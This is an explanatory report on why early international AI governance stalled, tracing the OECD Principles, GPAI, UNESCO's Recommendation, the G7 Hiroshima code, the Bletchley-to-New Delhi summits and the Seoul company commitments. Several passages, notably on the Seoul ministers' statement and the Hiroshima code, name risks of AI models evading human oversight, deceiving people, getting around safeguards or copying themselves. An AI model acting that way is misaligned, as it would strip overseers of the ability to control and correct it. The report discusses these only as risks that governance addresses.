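# Why early international AI governance efforts stalled

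## What is an international AI agreement, and which existed before 2023?

International AI governance is the set of agreements, forums and institutions through which governments jointly try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Diplomats first met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, in 2014. Governments adopted the first general principles for AI in 2019. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted a rush of summits, declarations and new bodies, many of them concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By 2025 the main efforts had lost their safety agenda, the support of the United States, or both. A partial revival between the United States and China began only in 2026.

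Most of what governments signed in those years is not legally binding. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for an AI treaty, notes that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. "Agreement" is therefore a loose term here, covering instruments that differ in legal force and membership.

### Legal force and membership

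A binding treaty creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it by formally consenting under their own constitutional procedures. The example for AI is the framework convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature in 2024.

Soft law covers declarations, principles and voluntary commitments that carry no legal obligation. One example is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a group of 38 mostly rich market democracies, issues Decisions, which legally bind all members except those that abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. Governments that adhere to Recommendations still make a political commitment and are expected to "do their best to implement them".

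Some voluntary AI commitments are made by companies rather than governments. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen AI companies made a set of promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A company that drops one of these promises breaks no international obligation.

International AI agreements also differ in how many countries take part. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a worldwide instrument on AI ethics in 2021. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, wrote its own AI instrument in 2023. Agreements between two countries are rarer. In Lima in November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), following the political scientist John Ruggie, defines multilateralism as coordination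 among three or more states under general principles, so the Biden-Xi statement is not, strictly speaking, multilateral.

Small groups reach agreements faster because their members already share many views, while large groups have less common ground but more legitimacy. A group's size doesn't determine how binding its agreement is. Nearly every state adopted the UNESCO text, for example, but applying it is voluntary.

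### Secretariats, consensus and verification

The G7 has no secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares meetings, drafts papers and presses governments to keep their promises. Its presidency passes to another country each January, and a project that one host cares about can easily lapse under the next. This is a large part of why the G7 handed the follow-up of its AI code to the OECD.

Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision. States like the rule because they can't be outvoted, and because every participant has accepted any text that is adopted. But talks can move only as fast as the least willing government allows. The UN talks on autonomous weapons use this rule.

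Parties to an agreement use verification to check that the others comply. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, visit nuclear sites and compare the material they find with what the government declared. Reporting is much weaker, since each party describes its own conduct and nobody has to check whether the description is accurate. Some of the early AI instruments include reporting, but none includes verification.

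### Four tests of momentum

Four tests help to decide whether such an effort has stalled. The first is participation, meaning how many states joined and whether they stayed active. Natorski observes that only a few take part continuously in the most significant forums. The second is precision, meaning whether an outsider could tell that a party had broken its word. "Promote trustworthy AI" is too vague for that, while "publish test results before release" is almost precise enough. The third is whether both the United States and China are included. Companies in those two countries build most frontier models, so rules without both leave a large part of the technology untouched. The fourth is delivery, meaning whether the signatories did what they had promised.

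The tests pull against each other. A vague text attracts signatures cheaply, so a long list of signatories may be a sign of weakness.

Some analysts would reject the word "stalled". Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that having many overlapping forums is a strength. Overlap provides redundancy, since some efforts will fail while others do better than expected, and a single central body would adapt too slowly to the technology. On this view, a forum can fade without governance as a whole having stalled. The disagreement is largely about the purpose of governance. The early record looks respectable if the aim is shared vocabulary and habits of cooperation, but thin if the aim is to constrain what developers do. The OECD Principles illustrate both assessments.

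### The OECD AI Principles (2019)

The OECD developed its AI principles quickly. It decided in May 2018 to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the principles on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries signed up at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD text. China does not adhere to the OECD principles themselves, and welcoming the G20 version is the closest it has come.

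Half of the OECD text sets out five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The other half makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding, labour markets and international cooperation. The language is soft throughout. For example, under a clause the OECD added in 2024, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The text doesn't set a threshold for that risk or name an authority to decide what is appropriate.

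The only check on compliance is a periodic report by the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, on which the adhering governments themselves sit. In its 2024 report, the committee concluded that adherents were implementing the Principles. The next report is due by 2029, and after that the committee must report at least once every ten years.

The Principles lasted nonetheless, and in 2026 the OECD counted 47 adherents, including the United States. The OECD's definition of an "AI system", which it revised in 2023 with generative AI in mind, now appears in laws and guidance in the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations. This definition may be the most useful thing any of the early instruments produced. It doesn't oblige developers to do anything, but regulators who share it can at least compare their rules.

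### The Global Partnership on AI (2020)

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) grew out of a more ambitious proposal by Canada and France for an International Panel on AI. They modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments of climate science inform governments worldwide. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) reports that every G7 member except the United States backed the plan at the 2019 summit in Biarritz, and that the United States joined in 2020, partly to steer the body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The first Trump administration also insisted on a new name because it wanted no association with the climate panel. GPAI started in 2020 with 15 founding members, including India and the European Union.

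According to Brookings, three things then went wrong. Canada and France ran the substantive work through centres in Montreal and Paris, so other members felt little ownership. Funding was uncertain because the founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small or voluntary, and there was also high staff turnover. The worst problem was confusion over GPAI's purpose. The experts who joined believed they would recommend policy, while several governments, including the American one, thought policy was their own job and GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use.

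Membership nevertheless grew to 29 by 2024. In July of that year GPAI merged into the OECD's AI work, forming a partnership of 44 countries (OECD, 2024). Brookings presents the merger as a solution to the funding and structural problems. *Two global AI initiatives merge* (Science|Business, 2024) describes it as an unexpected end to a "hyper-ambitious" plan and a sign of how hard it is to reach global consensus. Both readings seem right, since the merger rescued the organisation but meant giving up the original idea.

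The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 member countries and the European Union as of 2026. The United States is still a member, despite talk of a general American withdrawal, but China is not. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD Principles, show an active role in responsible AI, be able to nominate experts and pay €20,000 a year. Existing members must also admit it by consensus. Beyond that, members have no obligations to each other about their conduct in AI, so there is no compliance to check.

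### The UNESCO Recommendation (2021)

China did take part in the next instrument, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reported that all 193 member states adopted it unanimously in November 2021. The United States was not among them, having left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is far longer than the OECD text, with 141 paragraphs and eleven policy areas, including gender, culture, the environment and health. It addresses governments first, but also gives ethical guidance to companies and other users. Some passages are quite specific. For example, governments should ensure that people can tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system that imitates one, and can ask for a human instead. But member states apply all of it "on a voluntary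 basis" and monitor themselves, and they "may wish to consider" an ethics commission or an observatory to do the monitoring.

UNESCO offers countries help instead of checking their compliance. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology examines whether a country has the laws, skills and institutions to govern AI. By 2025, UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries, mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, a survey by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. India launched its own assessment at the 2026 New Delhi summit, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*. This work gives practical help to ministries with few specialists. However, the assessment measures preparation, so a country can score well without having carried out the Recommendation.

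The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. Michigan Public (2025) quoted the State Department's complaint about "divisive social and cultural causes", so AI was not the stated reason. The exit takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to To Vima, a Greek newspaper. By then, the United States will have been a UNESCO member for about three and a half of the first five years of UNESCO's AI instrument, which has the widest membership of any.

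### The G7 Hiroshima code (2023)

By 2023 governments had become worried more specifically about the powerful general-purpose models that a handful of companies were training. Under Japan's presidency, the G7 responded with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which sets out eleven voluntary actions for those companies. Developers should test models before release, using both internal and independent external testers, and check whether the models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, have offensive cyber capabilities, or could copy themselves. They should also publish reports on each significant new release, protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, and label AI-generated content where they can. The code is much more precise than the OECD and UNESCO texts. The G7 meant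 it to serve while governments worked out "more enduring" rules.

The G7 also promised tools for monitoring. Its *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains that in 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of tracking how companies applied the code. The result is a public questionnaire about a company's practices, which the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* dates to 7 February 2025.

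By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 dated 2025 and 35 dated 2026. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic filed in both years, while Amazon and SoftBank filed in 2025 but not yet in 2026. No report came from China. The OECD does not review, screen or verify what companies submit, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

The scheme has grown by moving away from its original target. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) relaunched it in a simpler form for small and medium-sized firms and for companies that only use AI, and said that more than 50 companies had pledged to report. Ten of the 35 reports from 2026 are French, including one from the Paris transport operator RATP, and a Korean preparatory school has filed twice. More organisations now take part, but the average report gives governments less information about frontier AI. The scheme has also kept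 its diplomatic support. A "Friends Group" of countries inside and outside the G7, which had 53 members in 2024 by Brookings' count, adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

### Timeline, 2014 to December 2026

These four instruments were among many international efforts to govern AI. The main attempts appear below, excluding the many regional initiatives that ITU lists, such as an AI forum between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in May 2025. CCW is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for talks on autonomous weapons.

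| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | CCW states hold their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons | Talks |
| Apr 2016 | G7 ministers raise AI governance at Takamatsu, Japan | Talks |
| Dec 2016 | CCW states set up a formal expert group on autonomous weapons | Talks |
| May 2019 | OECD adopts its AI Principles | Soft law |
| Jun 2019 | G20 leaders welcome principles drawn from the OECD's | Soft law |
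| Nov 2019 | CCW states endorse eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons | Soft law |
| Jun 2020 | Fifteen founding members launch GPAI | New body |
| Nov 2021 | UNESCO adopts its Recommendation | Soft law |
| Feb 2023 | First summit on military AI issues a call to action in The Hague | Soft law |
| Oct 2023 | G7 publishes the Hiroshima code | Soft law, for companies |
| Nov 2023 | First AI summit, Bletchley Park | Soft law |
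| Mar 2024 | UN General Assembly adopts a US-sponsored resolution on AI | Soft law |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva | Talks |
| May 2024 | AI summit in Seoul | Soft law and company commitments |
| Jul 2024 | UN General Assembly adopts a China-sponsored resolution on AI | Soft law |
| Jul 2024 | GPAI merges with the OECD's AI work | Merger |
| Sep 2024 | Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature | Binding treaty |
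| Sep 2024 | UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact | Soft law |
| Nov 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use | Soft law, two countries |
| Feb 2025 | OECD opens the Hiroshima reporting scheme | Company reports |
| Feb 2025 | AI summit in Paris | Soft law |
| Jul 2025 | US announces its exit from UNESCO | Withdrawal |
| Jul 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposal |
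| Aug 2025 | UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | New bodies |
| Feb 2026 | AI summit in New Delhi | Soft law |
| May 2026 | OECD widens the Hiroshima scheme to smaller firms | Company reports |
| Sep 2026 | US and China set up the SI Dialogue ("SI" for "super intelligence"), which China calls the AI Dialogue | Talks, two countries |
| 31 Dec 2026 | US exit from UNESCO takes effect | Withdrawal |

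## What did governments agree at the AI summits, and how did the agenda change?

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, first at Bletchley Park and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each summit produced at least one text, but none was legally binding. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. In New Delhi, three times as many countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

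### The four texts side by side

| | Bletchley (Nov 2023) | Seoul (May 2024) | Paris (Feb 2025) | New Delhi (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 87 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN fund for farming |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
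| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Firmest promise | Support a research network on frontier AI safety; meet again in 2024 | Work towards proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Keep addressing AI's risks to reliable information; study its effects on jobs | Continue to cooperate |

Governments kept joining after the summits closed, so published totals differ. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. For Paris, ThePrint's *Paris summit calls for human-centric approach* counted 58 countries when the hosts released the statement, and The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 61 a year later. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian public information portal, gives 91 countries and organisations for New Delhi, compared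 with the 88 in The Week's title.

None of the texts obliges a government to pass a law, inspect a company or report to anyone, so the strength of each commitment depends on its verb. At Bletchley governments "resolve" to cooperate and to support research. The Seoul ministers made the most precise promise of the series, because an outsider could check whether it was kept. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before Paris. In Paris governments only "note" the voluntary safety commitments from earlier summits, which eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade, explained is just short of ignoring them in diplomatic language. The New Delhi signatories "take note" six times, always of something voluntary or of a reference document.

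Word counts give a rough measure of how the agenda changed. The counts below come from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), the copy of the Paris statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), and *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026). They cover only the body of each text, excluding titles, headings, lists of countries and the annex on safety science that the Seoul leaders adopted. The count for "safety" includes names such as "AI Safety Summit" but not the word "safe", and the count for "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

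| Text | "Safety" | "Risk" | Strongest wording on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 12 | 18 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, leaders | 8 | 4 | "the broad range of risks from AI" |
| Seoul, ministers | 20 | 22 | "severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight |
| Paris | 4 | 1 | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi | 0 | 0 | "potential security aspects" |

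The texts differ in length, so small differences in the counts mean little, and one of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris statement comes from the name of the Bletchley summit. But the wording in the last column follows the same trend as the counts. The language about danger is strongest in the Seoul ministers' text. In Paris it narrows to AI's effect on reliable information, and by New Delhi it refers only to security "aspects" that deserve more study.

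### How China came to sign at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China against the wishes of some in his party. In a speech the week before the summit, he argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Beijing accepted partly because it wanted an audience for its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals launched two weeks before the summit that stressed the equal right of all countries to develop AI. China was not a member of the G7, which was writing its code for AI companies that autumn.

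The declaration was also easy for China to sign. Governments accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They welcomed help for developing countries, and they mentioned human rights but not democracy.

The governments at Bletchley were more specific about the dangers than one might expect from such a mixed group. They distinguished deliberate misuse of frontier models from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that don't do what their makers wanted. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh credits Bletchley with taking seriously, at least implicitly, the idea that AI companies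 might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people.

China helped describe the danger from AI in general terms at the summit, but it was not part of a smaller group that met on the second day to discuss how governments should work with developers on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the leaders of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, along with ten Western AI companies and cloud providers.

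### What Seoul added

Six months later the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. They wrote that cooperation on AI should "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that China would have found hard to accept. Their ministers then met a wider group, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

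China sent a delegation to Seoul. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block* calls China's reasons for not signing "not entirely clear" and suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as promoting a Western view of AI governance. The make-up of the leaders' group supports that guess, but the guess doesn't explain everything, since the ministers' statement doesn't mention democracy, and India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia all signed it.

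The ministers' statement turned the general concern expressed at Bletchley into specific risks that could in principle be measured. Governments recognised that a model could pose severe risks by giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or by escaping human oversight, whether by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They listed factors an assessor might consider, including the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people use it. They also accepted a role in promoting credible outside evaluation of models built in their own countries. The summit also produced the company commitments on safety frameworks and a plan to link the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

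The agenda also began to widen in Seoul. The Korean and British co-chairs made "innovation" and "inclusivity" equal priorities with safety, and the ministers' statement has paragraphs on small businesses, energy consumption, retraining and access for developing countries. Brookings noted that these parts contained few next steps compared with the part on safety. It warned, before Donald Trump's election to a second term and the Paris summit, that it would be hard to keep the process focused.

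### Paris and the two refusals

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, with India as co-chair, and organised the preparation around five themes: public interest, the future of work, trust and security, global governance, and innovation. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, by a member of the steering committee, describes a deliberate move away from the earlier meetings' focus on safety, with regular working groups and open calls for ideas. France also used the summit to promote itself, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe.

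The Paris summit moved safety to the margins. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, experts presented on security threats and company safety frameworks at hastily arranged side meetings in hotels around the city. The new scientific report on AI safety was given a back room. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, published in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, reports that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI could end or permanently cripple humanity, as "science fiction".

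The resulting statement is mostly about public benefit. Its signatories wanted AI to be accessible, open, ethical and sustainable, promised help to developing countries, and called for avoiding "market concentration". They tied their work to the United Nations and its Global Digital Compact. They also backed observatories to study how AI changes jobs, and discussed AI's energy use. Some of these concerns, such as the concentration of the industry in a few firms, had received little attention at Bletchley.

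The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign. The British government complained that the text "didn’t provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with harder questions of national security. Washington's reasons are less certain. The Times reported during the summit that American negotiators had asked for a statement that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text left out existential risk but mentioned the other two. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation that language on diversity and inclusion was another obstacle, while eTrade for all suspects that the US objected to the UN's prominent role. Both explanations fit the Trump administration's positions elsewhere, but they are inferences by outsiders.

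Vice President JD Vance stated the general American position much more clearly. "I am not here to talk about AI safety," he told the summit, and he attacked countries that burden AI companies with regulation. He presented the United States as the partner of choice for countries that wanted to adopt AI quickly. He also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. This is a serious point, because large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals. It applies less well to the Paris statement, which imposed no regulations and criticised concentration in the industry.

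Nobody changed the text to win over the two governments. Transformer had published a leaked draft the week before, and it found that the final version was identical. EU member states had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). France could have reopened the text, but every government that had approved it would then have had to review it again. China signed the statement, which was the first summit text without American support.

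### Why the United States could sign in New Delhi

Three months before India hosted the AI summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi seemed to want a fairly strong international agreement. Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* reported that, at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, he proposed a global compact on AI based on effective human oversight, "safety-by-design", transparency, and strict limits on the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also said that AI systems that affect human life or public trust should be open to audit. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* noted that this contradicted the position of the United States, which had rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump had boycotted the G20 meeting.

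The declaration issued in New Delhi in February contains none of those principles. India built its AI Impact Summit around three themes, People, Planet and Progress, and seven working areas that it called chakras, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. The signatories recognise that using AI requires affordable connections and computing, and they take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for spreading access to basic AI resources. They also take note of a library of successful uses that other countries could copy, a network of scientific institutions and guidance on retraining workers. This agenda may well be more relevant to a health ministry without its own data centre than a debate about self-replicating models.

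The American delegation maintained its earlier objections. Its leader, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, explicitly rejected global governance of AI, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Kratsios offered other countries "AI sovereignty", meaning that they would own and run American chips, models and infrastructure under local control.

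The text had changed. Measured against the demands that The Times reported in Paris, the New Delhi declaration mentions neither existential risk nor the United Nations, even though a UN fund endorsed it. It does recognise AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, but its answer is efficient systems, to which a government in favour of building data centres can hardly object. It does not mention human rights, diversity or frontier AI. Governments promise to respect national sovereignty, and they praise "industry-led voluntary measures". Wider access to AI also suits a government that wants to export it. The United States and every other government could sign all this without changing any policy.

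The endorsers included rivals such as Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States, and no bloc had to make concessions to join. China also endorsed, although its delegation was smaller and quieter than in Paris. IAPS suggests this may have been because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. In 2025 it declined to sign the Paris statement, saying the text was too vague on global governance and security. The New Delhi declaration is vaguer on both. It makes no proposal for governance and refers to the importance of security twice, in general terms. Either the British government had lowered its expectations, or it had not given all its reasons in 2025. A wish to stay aligned with the United States would explain both decisions, though no British minister has given that as the reason.

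As in Paris, the leaders had little left to negotiate. The Council of the European Union circulated a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the European Union, 2026), on 10 February. It matches the final version except for minor language corrections and the list of countries, which the draft lacks. So India had already written the voluntary wording into the draft more than a week before the summit. There is no record of who asked for that wording. Given Modi's Johannesburg principles and the American refusal in Paris, India most likely included it in exchange for Washington's signature.

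Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports governance researcher Marília Maciel's view that India broadened the debate but pushed many of its own priorities into working groups and voluntary schemes. On this account, even the development agenda received little commitment. No rich country promised money or computing power in the declaration.

### Critics and defenders of the wider agenda

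The Paris summit drew the harshest criticism. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, called the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Transformer complained that promises made in Seoul to work out risk thresholds had been ignored in Paris, in the same week that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned that human-level AI might be only a few years away. These critics thought the summits existed to address catastrophic risks and that the hosts had replaced that problem with easier ones.

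Ó hÉigeartaigh was also disappointed, but he advised against trying to steer the Indian summit back to the Bletchley agenda. He argued that a meeting covering extreme risk, economic growth and social inclusion together would set their supporters against each other and produce watered-down results. He thought safety and security needed their own narrower channels, which might suit the Trump administration better because rules for a handful of the most advanced models would not require broad regulation of the economy. His prediction of watered-down results proved largely accurate at the New Delhi summit.

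Defenders of the change think the early agenda was too narrow. eTrade for all called Paris a "triumph of clarity" because it turned attention from speculative dangers to jobs, consumer protection and market power. Another argument for the change is fairness, since people in countries left out of the first summit will also live with the effects of AI, and their governments had no say in the first texts. Bletchley had about 100 participants, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). Three African countries signed there, while twelve signed in New Delhi, along with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Fiji, Nepal and many others that Britain had not invited.

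Participation did widen, but unevenly. Sacha Alanoca and Chinasa Okolo, who welcome the less Western agenda, report that the New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants but kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the chief executives spoke. The dates also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi as a continuation of Paris, with both hosts moving away from governance and safety towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies. India's government announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion, again using the summit to showcase investment.

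The texts only partly support the idea that the summits gave up safety to bring in more countries. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) comes close to this idea, arguing that too many guests and competing issues prevent progress, and that smaller expert or regional meetings should develop solutions first. But in March 2024 the whole UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-sponsored resolution with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in its title. In Paris nearly sixty countries, most of them new to the process, signed a text that still mentioned human rights and the UN and kept some safety language, so the newcomers were evidently willing to accept those terms. That wording was dropped between Paris and New Delhi, when the United States came back.

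Two changes happened at the same time. Successive hosts added subjects that mattered to more countries and to their own industries, which crowded frontier AI out of the programme. The American government also turned against international rules for AI, and the easiest way to include it was to remove whatever it disliked. A wide agenda could have kept a section on severe risk, as the ministers' statement in Seoul did. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, with two tracks of participation and separate technical meetings, so that public engagement does not displace sustained work on frontier AI.

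### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

The series will continue at least until 2028. Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. It has appointed the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN laboratory, as its delegate. The two official priorities are the opportunities of AI for prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has therefore returned, at least in the programme. The Swiss Federal Council also wants to stress international law and fundamental rights. In July 2026 the minister Albert Rösti added the participation of developing countries to these aims, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the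 2028 one, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026).

The closest successor to the Bletchley agenda may come from outside the summit series. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The idea surfaced in September 2026, when Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" between the powers, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he described the compact's content to a parliamentary committee. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement and said nations should agree that people must always keep control of it.

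The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

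Much of this returns to the Seoul agenda. The ministers' statement of 2024 covered loss of control and outside evaluation, but neither of the two summit texts since then mentions them. The duty to report incidents would go further than Seoul, if governments adopted it as a duty. The compact has no text yet. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

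The G20 has the members Britain needs, including the United States, China, India and the EU, but it decides by consensus and has just moved in another direction. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that all its members, including China and Russia, backed an American accord on light-touch regulation in early September 2026. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes the common ground as a preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. Independent checks on developers could still fit the accord if an existing body carried them out, but it is unclear whether Washington would accept that reading.

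Under Burnham, Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. A delay to the compact may therefore delay the British law too. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to the compact.

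## Were the promises made at the summits kept?

Governments and companies mostly kept their summit promises to do research or publish something, but mostly failed to keep the ones that would have stopped somebody from doing something. In the table, "in form only" means that a document exists but doesn't do what was promised.

| Promise | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI | Governments, Bletchley | Delivered: an interim report and two full editions |
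| Let governments test models before release | Four companies, Bletchley | Delivered late and in part |
| Link the national AI safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU, Seoul | Delivered, though the word "safety" has gone |
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Sixteen companies in Seoul, four more later | Delivered by twelve of the twenty, not all on time |
| Set risk thresholds that outsiders can check | The same companies | In form only |
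| Hold back any model whose risks stay above the threshold | The same companies | In form only, and weaker since 2025 |
| Propose government thresholds for severe risk before Paris | 27 countries and the EU, Seoul | Dropped |

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. NVIDIA, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. Two of China's most important developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not join.

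AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains eight numbered commitments. Under the central ones, a company agrees to assess the severe risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which those risks would be "intolerable", explain how it will keep the risks below them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. If no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to a note, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds.

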